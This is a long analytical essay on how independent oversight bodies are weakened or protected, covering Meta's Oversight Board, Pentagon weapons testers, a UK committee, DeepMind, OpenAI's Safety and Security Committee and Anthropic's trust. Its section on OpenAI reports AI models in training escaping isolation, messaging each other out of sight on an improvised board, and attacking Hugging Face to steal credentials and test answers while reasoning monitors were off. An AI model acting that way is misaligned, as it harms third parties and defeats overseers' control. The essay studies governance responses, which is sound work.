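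It is unclear whether Meta consulted the board first. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* recounts that the board later criticized the change as hasty, and the board's later requests suggest that it had little say. In April 2025 it made 17 recommendations connected with the overhaul. In two of them it asked Meta to identify how the new rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people and people in poorer regions, and then to reduce those risks. An adviser would normally raise those questions before a change, and if Meta had answered them in January, it had not shown the board the answers.

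No rule required Meta to consult anyone, and the company decides when to request a policy advisory opinion from its Oversight Board. The board therefore has the same weakness as OpenAI's council, which ended up commenting on a product after OpenAI had announced it. Unlike the council, the board could object in public within months, and Meta had to reply.

The replies show how little a deadline can achieve by itself. Meta answered at least five of the recommendations on June 20, 58 days after the board published them. For all five, it said it was assessing feasibility. One of the five asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its rules and the related guidance. Feasibility is an odd reason to hesitate over such an edit, though there may be other arguments for keeping the word. When Meta updated its list a year later, in June 2026, all five answers were unchanged.

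Meta did consult the board on the next stage, taking Community Notes outside the United States, and the board agreed in November 2025 to give an opinion. Meta asked which factors it should consider in the rollout and how to weigh them, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). This let the board say when a country was too risky to include, and it recommended that Meta delay some launches until tests showed the safeguards worked. Meta replied in June 2026 that it would implement that guidance in part. By September, Meta was planning a test in 16 Latin American countries, and the board was warning publicly about the loss of independent fact-checking, according to a German news report, *Meta* (2026).

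### Elections and AI-made video in 2026

On October 20, in its sharpest public complaint of 2026, the board complained about Meta's treatment of two political accounts. Meta had wrongly removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, shortly before the US midterm elections. In Brazil, it had used its anti-fraud rules to restrict the advertising accounts of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics suspected suppression, according to Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*.

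The board's co-chairs treated both as errors and did not allege a political motive, but they said Meta's safeguards should have caught the errors. Meta's cross-check program can guarantee human review before the company acts against important civic accounts, and the co-chairs said it was unclear why the No Kings accounts were not in it (Oversight Board (2026)).

After Brazil's presidential election in October 2022, the board called on Meta to build a framework for measuring how well its election work performed, and to share the results. The co-chairs also said that four years and another Brazilian election later, Meta still published figures on activity, such as the number of accounts it had removed, but none that showed how effective its enforcement was or where it fell short.

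Meta now publishes a worldwide error rate, but not the figure the board wanted, which would show how it handled political accounts in the month before a vote. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That percentage is a share of everything posted, not of everything removed, and 0.1% of even 200 billion posts would be 200 million mistakes. Without the figure the board wanted, outsiders can't tell whether the No Kings removal was an isolated mistake or one of thousands.

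The board has been almost as blunt about AI-made video, calling Meta's existing rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", according to Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*. On the day it ruled on the Scottish councillor, the board also ordered Facebook to remove a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations, according to Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*. A majority of members wanted broader use of "high risk" labels, heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content, and data on when Meta applies its labels.

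Meta introduced AI labels in May 2024 in response to an earlier recommendation, so the board can fairly count it as a success. Two years later, Meta decided that a fabricated video of an elected politician did not merit a label. A host can carry out a recommendation and still leave much of the original problem in place, and a count of implemented recommendations won't show this.

### Has the board changed Meta?

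The evidence that publishing findings and requiring a response has influenced Meta is stronger than the Oversight Board's critics tend to acknowledge. Nearly all of it comes from recommendations that Meta was free to reject.

Since early 2025, Meta has let people who break one of its less serious rules for the first time complete a short lesson instead of receiving a strike against their account. The board had suggested this in its first advisory opinion. In three months, nearly three million users started the lesson and more than 80% finished it, so over two million people avoided a penalty, more than any series of rulings on single posts could have reached.

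Another change concerned "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta had removed posts that used it to refer to anyone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, and the word led to more removals than any other. Meta narrowed the rule after the board recommended doing so. The board's data team then measured a 19.5% rise in daily posts containing the word, among posts with more than 50,000 views. This only compares two periods, so news events could also have contributed to the rise.

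The board has also been persistent. In January 2021 it asked Meta to align the rules of Facebook and Instagram and to state where they differed. Meta had not done so by the end of 2023, but it has since unified them. Meta now lets the board review bans on whole accounts as well as posts, and the board issued its first ruling on an account ban in June 2026, as MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports. This wider remit suggests that Meta wants more from the board than the appearance of oversight.

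Most of the numbers in this case come from Meta's own systems, and no one can know what Meta would have done without the board. Regulators were also pressing it on several of these subjects. Still, the published record from recommendation to reply to rule change is much clearer than anything Axon or OpenAI has produced for its advisers.

But the board did not shape Meta's biggest moderation decision since the board was created. In a single announcement, Meta loosened its rules on hate speech and moved away from fact-checkers, and the board spent the following year asking for impact assessments. Critics have long questioned the board's influence. One told AFP that the board lacked power over systemic matters, and another that moderation had got worse during its existence, according to Dawn and Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*. The board has admitted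 to "frustrations".

Both cases are largely right. The board does handle some important matters, such as the rule on "shaheed", which affected the speech of millions of people. But in the cases where it succeeded, Meta's leaders seem to have had no strong reason to resist. Several of its successes allowed more speech or reduced penalties, which suited the direction the company took in 2025. The board has had much less success when it asked Meta to publish evidence that could embarrass the company, or to reconsider something Zuckerberg had personally announced. This pattern is based on a few prominent cases, and a review of all 317 recommendations might find exceptions.

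By the test for neutralization, Meta has not neutralized the board's oversight of individual posts or of most Meta rules, but it comes close to doing so for oversight of how well it protects elections. The board has said publicly that the figures are missing, but it cannot reach a finding about Meta's performance without them.

### A response rule that outsiders can check

Meta's promise to respond within 60 days is one of the better response rules at any company, and its weak points show what to add. Readers should be able to tell from the published documents and their dates whether the host has kept the rule, without having to trust either side.

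Much of the work of getting the host to answer falls to the oversight body. Each recommendation should make one request and state in advance what would count as carrying it out. The board learned this after it asked Meta for a report on how the company had enforced all its rules during the pandemic, and Meta answered with a promise about its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation. Shiffman and colleagues attribute the confusion partly to the board, which had combined several requests and set no benchmark.

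The host should then have to accept in full, accept a named part, or refuse. It should give reasons in every case and a date for anything it accepts. A large company often can't set a date within 60 days because several teams have to agree on it. This is the main reason the board rates about half of Meta's first replies as only "somewhat comprehensive". The rule can allow for this by giving the host one extension of up to six months if it replies that it is still studying the question. If the host doesn't reply by the first deadline, or hasn't accepted or refused by the end of the extension, that should count as a refusal, and the body should be free to publish a list of both kinds of case.

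The host should still be allowed to answer "We already do this," but it should have to say when the practice began and give evidence of it. Neither the host nor the oversight body should then count the practice as a change the body brought about.

The body, rather than the host, should decide when an item is finished, using the test it set at the start. Where the proof is confidential, the host can show it to the body's staff, who then confirm publicly that they have seen it. For example, Meta cited privacy when it refused to give the board a list of CrowdTangle researchers, but it could have let the board's staff check how long each had waited for access without handing over any names. If the host thinks the body is being unreasonable about an item, it should be able to say so beside the entry.

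The host and the oversight body should publish the same table, starting with the number of recommendations the host has proved it fully carried out. For Meta's board, that number would have been 60 out of 317. That is less flattering than a headline of 74%, to the board as well as to Meta, since a body that depends on its host's goodwill also likes to look effective.

All this takes the host time. The board made 48 recommendations in 2024, almost one a week, and some required work from several product teams. A cap of perhaps 30 a year would be a fair exchange for stricter replies, and might lead the board to put its most important requests first. The board should be able to use one of those 30 to get a reply to any finding it has published. The co-chairs' October statement on elections, for example, was not a formal recommendation, so the 60-day promise does not appear to cover it.

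Under these terms, Meta could still have kept the word "transgenderism" in its rules, but it would have had to say so and give its reasons by December 20, 2025.

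## Securing staff, money and continued existence

An oversight body needs staff to read the host's records and check its replies, and the host often pays those staff. When the host also employs them, it decides their promotions and next postings, so an analyst who writes a harsh report may be criticizing a future manager. A host that can close the body may never need to, because members who want their work to continue have a reason to avoid conflict with the host.

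Budget cuts are also easier to defend than dismissals or refusals to hand over records. Every organization has to save money at times, and nobody can show what an analyst lost to the cuts would have found.

### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The US armed services test their own new weapons. In 1983, after scandals such as M16 rifles jamming in combat in Vietnam, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to judge those tests independently. The office checks that the services design their tests properly, run them as designed and draw conclusions that the data support.

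The legal position of the Pentagon's operational testing office looks strong. Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president must choose a director without regard to political affiliation and give Congress the reasons for any removal. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the military services must share test results and admit the director's observers, and the president's budget must show the office's spending separately. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that allies of the weapons industry in Congress tried and failed to abolish the office in the defense bill for 1996.

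On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed most of the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office with a two-page memo. The memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, put its senior leaders on leave, appointed an acting director and ended its contractor support within a week. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

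Sources disagree about how many people worked at the Pentagon's testing office before the reorganization. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94, including 82 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites GAO, Congress's auditor, for a figure of 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. But the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 authorized civilian positions before the memo.

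| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The table also shows that the office partly recovered, which critics seldom mention. By January 2026 it had 15 more civilian positions than Hegseth had allowed, most of them in space and cyber.

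The office lost more contractors than employees. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* puts their number at 100 to 200, many of them from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, predicted that those who remained would "unquestionably fail at their mission". He and another former official suspected that the department wanted to field new systems quickly, above all Golden Dome, a planned US missile shield. Anonymous sources told Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, that the office's plans to oversee Golden Dome's testing had helped trigger the cut, but the memo doesn't mention the program.

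### Testing since the cut

A year later, the office's remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs in fields they didn't know, or both. The institute also managed the office's test data, so ending its contract left staff without normal access to the data for about two months. Losing secure rooms made classified work harder. The office no longer has senior civilian deputies, who had dealt with the military leaders of weapons programs on more equal terms.

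GAO concludes that the reorganization streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The staff's warning that weapons may reach troops with undocumented flaws is evidence of a risk, but it comes from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs. A flaw that the office missed in 2025 might not appear for years.

The number of weapons programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. *Sen. Warren, Rep. Norcross Press Pentagon on Refusal to Provide Justification* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, reports that the Pentagon sent her a "current" list of 251 programs in August 2025, and that two days later the oversight office removed 94 programs from its website and dated the shorter list to late July. The 94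 included the aircraft meant to replace the Army's Black Hawk helicopters.

Programs in a fast-track category called the middle tier are especially likely to go unreviewed. Only 15 of the roughly 110 middle-tier programs were on the list in February 2026. The office's staff worry that the services may use the category to avoid realistic testing.

The office still reports. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) runs to more than 340 pages, and in it the acting director, Carroll Quade, wrote that the office had "maintained its objectivity and independence". But the cut came nearly eight months into the year the report covers, so the next report will be better evidence of the cut's effect. By the test for neutralization, the office can still reach an unwelcome finding about a major weapon on its list, but it has little chance of reaching one about a weapon it no longer oversees.

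AI systems are a growing part of what needs testing. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) calls for deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department argues that in a race, moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

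Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers needed to be removed, but object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate the AI it now deploys so quickly. In May it raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators. A presidential memorandum in June made the reliability of military AI a priority but did not assign the work to an office or fund it.

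The department has a division for responsible AI, whose tasks include testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026. That month the department counted 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The division belongs to the office that promotes AI across the department. Since August 2025, that office has answered to the under secretary who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. The division would therefore be a poor substitute for independent testers even if all ten positions were filled.

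GAO has asked whether the law should explicitly require the weapons testers to cover programs below the "major" category, which probably include many AI tools. Without such a requirement, independent testing of those tools is the kind of "non-statutory" function that Hegseth told the testers' office to eliminate.

### The withdrawn reports and Congress's repair

In late July 2026 the testing office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from them into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, since current models are good at this kind of work, but the removal did little to address it because anyone with the direct links could still open the files. POGO, the watchdog group that had opposed the nuclear safety order, found them online on August 17 and republished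 them.

Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, summarizing a Bloomberg report, says that the office's own director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. A body's legal right to publish doesn't help readers if its leader chooses not to use it. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress with no limits on distribution, and lawmakers believe that clause is meant to ensure public release. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes posting the reports online as a legal obligation. Naming the public website in the clause would leave less room for dispute about whether the reports must be posted there.

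Congress had already tried to protect the office's resources. A December 2025 law requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. It bars the secretary from shrinking seven testing programs, including cyber assessment, until the end of September 2027, unless 30 days have passed since Congress received a plan. The law also requires the office to report on the command system for homeland missile defense, which brings part of Golden Dome back under review.

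The administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft. The law does not say who decides whether funding is sufficient, so the secretary can maintain that the smaller sum is enough. The ban on shrinking named programs is easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether a program still has its staff.

### A British committee whose staff work for the department it oversees

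The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee gets its staff from the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of the British government, and oversees substantial parts of that department. In 2013 the government agreed that the committee's office should move out of the Cabinet Office, and promised safeguards in the meantime so that nobody under scrutiny could influence the staff. In May 2025 the committee announced that these safeguards had been "comprehensively dismantled" (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025).

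Before the 2024 election, the Intelligence and Security Committee decided to move its office and told the responsible minister what changes this would require. It also asked for a modest increase in staff. The committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) lists 15.1 full-time posts and a budget of £1.84 million, both set in 2013, although the intelligence agencies have grown enormously since then. According to Westminster Brief's *Intelligence and Security Committee*, an opposition spokesman told the Commons in June 2025 that about £3 billion of annual spending had no oversight as a result.

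However independent the committee's members are, they depend on staff employed by the Cabinet Office, which they are investigating. Staff choose which papers to put in front of busy parliamentarians and draft most of the questions. They may do this with complete integrity, but a member who receives a thin briefing can't tell whether there was little to report or the author left material out to be cautious. The Cabinet Office also helps clear the committee's reports, as it did with the report on Russia, so staff may have to argue with their own department over redactions.

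The government has not defended the arrangement in any detail. Asked in mid-2025 whether it would publish a response, a minister said only that the Cabinet Office was "engaging constructively" with the committee (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2025). One practical argument for the arrangement is that the Cabinet Office already has secure rooms and vetted staff. That justifies renting space and borrowing security services from the Cabinet Office, but not giving it control over the committee's staff.

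In December 2025 the committee was encouraged that ministers recognized its need for independence and were looking for "a workable solution". They had not found one by February 23, 2026, when Julian Lewis, the committee's former chairman, was still urging the government to grant what the committee had wanted for years (Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026)). The 2013 promise had no date, and the staff had not moved more than twelve years later.

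### DeepMind's review panel and ethics board

An oversight body can also disappear because the part of the organization it oversees disappears. DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, started a health division in 2016 and invited unpaid outsiders to form an Independent Review Panel, which would examine the division every year. The division was developing Streams, an app that warns hospital staff when a patient may have a kidney injury, and one London hospital trust had given it the records of about 1.6 million patients. The panel, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert, could question staff and see the company's agreements with hospitals. DeepMind gave it money to commission its own investigations, including a security audit, and the panel published its findings.

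The panel produced two annual reports, in 2017 and 2018. In the second, it pressed DeepMind to explain how it would make money and remain independent of Alphabet, Google's parent. In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google. It said the panel had been set up for a British company and was unlikely to suit a global effort, and the panel ended.

DeepMind had a point, since nine people chosen to look at a few British hospitals may not be the right group to oversee health products worldwide. It closed the panel openly and explained why, as Google did with its AI council a few months later, so this was not neutralization in the strict sense. But patients lost their outside reviewers just as the panel's main worry was coming true. A replacement could have started work before the transfer, with the old panel staying on until then.

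DeepMind's health panel left two reports that people can still read and cite against the company. Much less is known about the ethics board that Google reportedly promised as a condition of buying DeepMind. Google never published the board's members, terms or findings. The board may have met and given excellent advice, but outsiders could not rely on it and would have had no way to notice if Google had stopped convening it.

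### How JASON survived losing its sponsor

JASON is a group of scientists, most of them professors, who have advised the US government on technical and often secret questions since 1960. It chooses its own members. In 2002, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, pressed it to accept some candidates. The group refused, and DARPA stopped sponsoring it. Another Pentagon office then took over the sponsorship.

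In spring 2019 the Pentagon let JASON's main contract end, saying it now needed one study instead of several. Other agencies also commissioned studies through that contract, so its end threatened all of the group's work. Within weeks, NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, provided its own contract, and the group continued its work.

JASON is more like a contractor than an embedded oversight body, because its clients usually choose the questions. Its survival is still instructive because several agencies valued its advice, and one had the money and motive to rescue it. But all the agencies depended on a contract that one client could end, which left the group vulnerable.

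### Comparing the protections

A separate budget line makes a cut visible, but the weapons testers had one and lost most of their staff anyway. The line would protect the office better if the director also sent Congress an independent estimate of what the office needs, so that lawmakers could compare it with the secretary's request. Directors will tend to ask for too much, so the estimate should be advisory. GAO has also asked whether the director has enough authority over staffing. If the director controlled the number and grade of posts within an approved budget, no one else could cut two-thirds of them by memo.

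An endowment gives stronger protection, because the body lives on income from money the host has already given up. Meta's trust for its Oversight Board provides some of this protection, but it needs topping up. At a 4% annual return, a true endowment would need £46 million to cover the British committee's £1.84 million budget. A large technology company could easily afford that for a body of similar size, but the weapons testers would need billions of dollars. The host also can't withdraw an endowment if the board is lazy, so an endowed body needs some outside review of its work, perhaps every five years.

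Having several clients spreads the risk, provided that each has its own contract. AI evaluators could work with several developers and take grants from foundations, so that they could survive losing one company. This works less well for a body whose work depends on one host's secrets. An evaluator known for harsh findings may also lose several clients at once.

DeepMind's panel needed a term of office that outlasted the reorganization. Its mandate could have let it keep overseeing the product and the patient records, wherever they went, for at least two years after any transfer. The hospitals could have insisted on this, because Google needed new contracts with them. Such a clause may burden a buyer with a board it didn't choose, and it should lapse once an equally powerful successor board has begun work.

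None of these protections would fix the British committee's problem, which is that the Cabinet Office employs its staff. Parliament could employ them instead and pay them from its own budget, with the Cabinet Office limited to security vetting.

### When the host is right to cut

Some oversight bodies should shrink or close. Offices add tasks over time, and the people who run them seldom offer to give any up. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who values the weapons testers, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that their scope had expanded and that "scaling it back might make some sense". He also called their work burdensome. A rule that made every oversight body permanent would leave hosts paying for reviews that nobody needs and make them slower to create new bodies.

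A host with a good case for closing an oversight body can present it before the closure. It can list the tasks it wants to end and say who else does each of them with equal independence. It can also show how many months the body's reviews added to projects and how often they found something others had missed. If nearly all of the body's past findings repeat what the host's own testers had already reported, the body is probably redundant. The host's case is also more credible if it lets the body finish its open reviews, publish a reply to the closure plan and leave its reports where people can read them.

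Hegseth's memo cites a comprehensive internal review, but the department had supplied no analysis to justify the cut as of May 2026, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The testing office began analyzing its own workload only after Congress inquired, when most of the staff had already gone. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments have found no undue delay or expense from the testing. The redundancy argument assumes that the services' own testers can take over, but the lawmakers' letter refers to the services cutting their testing capabilities too.

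## Giving a body power to block, and someone outside to enforce it

A host can cut an adviser's staff or ignore its reports. A body whose consent the host needs should be harder to ignore. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given people outside management more than a right to advise. But when OpenAI's board used its strongest power, to dismiss the chief executive, the decision was reversed after four days.

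### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A board of directors is normally part of the host, but this one is a useful test of formal power because its directors had a duty to a charitable mission and the company's investors could not vote on their appointment.

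The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the company's value lay largely in its staff, who were free to leave. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Investors also pressed for his return. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced Altman's return on November 21 and that most of the directors behind the dismissal left the board.

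An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous product. But it does show how much a legal power can depend on other people's cooperation. To replace a chief executive, a board needs a willing successor, staff who stay and investors who keep paying. The directors had also explained the dismissal to staff only briefly and in general terms, which gave employees little reason to accept the possible collapse of the company.

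Holding back one model for three weeks needs much less cooperation than dismissing the company's leader. Few engineers would resign over it, and the company would lose some revenue. A body that can only dismiss the leader has to choose between doing nothing and starting a crisis, so a narrower power may be more useful in practice.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024 OpenAI gave a narrower power to its Safety and Security Committee, which until then had only made recommendations. The committee could now delay launches until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman left the committee. Fortune (2024) named four members: Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department and chairs the committee; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former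 general counsel of Sony. Of the directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a board seat.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake and the right to appoint and remove every director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 commitments. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, checked OpenAI's record on each. The most relevant commitments are below, with one later development.

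| Commitment | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| The committee may require safety measures, up to halting a release | It had formally requested two delays by May 2026 |
| A contract gives the committee a right of approval over the company's safety and security actions | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | The rule is in the company's charter |
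| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but may observe its meetings | Kolter remains in this position |
| Within a year, a second director will serve only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano, appointed in September 2026 |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No sign of staff dedicated to oversight as of September 2026 |
| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No report as of September 2026, shortly before the first was due |

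The committee's mandate looks broad. According to Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, the attorneys general define "safety and security issues" to include everything the committee's members do and decide. If so, the committee can bring a subject within the rule by acting on it, and OpenAI can't exclude that subject by redefining a term. The committee can also halt a model that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, so OpenAI can't avoid a halt by setting them low. But OpenAI has not said how it interprets the definition or published the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

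It is also unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, an internal group makes a recommendation, and Altman or a delegate decides. Stokel-Walker says the committee can intervene in that process. The unpublished contract may give the committee a stronger position, like that of a US hospital review board.

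The committee has used its power. In November 2025, Kolter would not tell Fortune (2025) whether it had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Six months later, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He also said that its requests for more data had held up other models, and he reported no resistance from the company. The public still doesn't know which models were delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime.

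The committee's main weakness is that its members also help govern the company. Fortune reported in 2025 that the three members other than Kolter sat on the company's board. In early September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors sat on that board, and Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's company is a major OpenAI customer. A director may therefore have to vote for a delay as a committee member and then answer for the lost revenue as a member of the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

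OpenAI has an argument for some overlap. Directors who sit on both boards know the company's plans, while an isolated committee would depend on managers to brief it. But the right to observe meetings meets much of this need. Kolter and Christiano, who was appointed about a month before the one-year deadline, both have that right without a vote on the company's board. The same arrangement could work for every member of the committee.

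### The models that broke out

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the committee's oversight. According to Not For Private Gain, whose account draws largely on OpenAI's disclosures, models in training had found a way onto the internet about two months earlier. By May 12, agents meant to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed but did not understand why it mattered.

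On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it, erasing the message board in the process, and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents soon found another way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, taking more than 17,000 actions, stealing credentials and copying private code. They were trying to steal the answers to the test, according to a multistate letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026). OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

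Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring AI systems used inside the company, but it was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The critics don't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. They also doubt that a few part-time directors without dedicated staff could have supervised such work.

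OpenAI called the attack a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI, and said the committee would oversee its investigation. It published a technical report in August, and METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, published a short independent investigation. OpenAI also paused a significant number of training and testing jobs until they met stricter security rules, and promised to update the Preparedness Framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

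The staff's decision on June 27 may have looked more reasonable then than it does now, because hacking is expected in a test of hacking skill. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during tests that summer, so OpenAI's governance can't be the whole explanation.

Still, a power to halt releases was of little use here because the harm came from a series of small decisions about unreleased models, such as whether to leave a test running or how soon to resume it. The committee's mandate covers OpenAI's development of models as well as their release, so it could have examined those decisions if it had known about them. The test for neutralization here is whether the committee could have concluded in late June that the model tests should stop. That depends on what staff told it, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

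A rule on reporting incidents would help more than a stronger veto. It could require staff to tell the committee's chair within a day whenever a model reaches a network or system it was supposed to be kept out of, and let the chair pause that test for up to a week. Some alarms would be false, and a pause wastes expensive computing time. The chair would also need at least one engineer who can read the logs and doesn't report to the team running the test.

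The committee also receives complaints from staff. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October addressed their letter to the committee, along with two other bodies, because it is responsible for safety (Korbak and colleagues).

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave outsiders power over who sits on its board instead of over its products. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company.

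Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Terms last one year, and the other trustees decide whether to renew them, whereas annual renewal at the Pentagon lets the host drop an adviser quietly. But Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

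*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in October 2026 four of the trust's five seats were filled. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organization. The others were the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Expertise in AI safety matters less for trustees who mainly choose directors than it would for a committee reviewing models. But the trust also advises Anthropic on the risks of AI, and knowing something about the subject helps trustees choose a good director for it.

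The trust has not always held the board majority that its seats are meant to give it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held each seat on October 7. The trust had filled three of its four seats, and the fourth had been empty since a director resigned in May. Common shareholders had elected the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected a third director. If the trust's directors had voted against the other three, the vote would have been tied, and the charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. There is no sign that the board ever split this way. But a body can lose power through an empty seat even when the body itself, rather than its host, is slow to fill it.

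#### Who can change the trust

The trust's designers gave shareholders a way to overrule it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that the majority required would grow over time. This was a safeguard against trustees misusing their position, which is a reasonable worry because trustees who choose their own successors are otherwise accountable to almost nobody.

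For years, however, outsiders could not tell how large the majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could make such changes without the trustees' consent. It also noted that the company and some long-standing groups of stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. As late as October 22, 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, reported that the terms were undisclosed.

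Four days later, Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public. It attached the trust and founder agreements as exhibits, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Because of securities law, future investors got information that people affected by Anthropic's models had lacked for three years.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the trust elects and removes a majority of directors. It also describes one new share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Other employees get a class of stock that votes only on limited matters. Public investors can buy shares but generally can't change the outcome of a vote.

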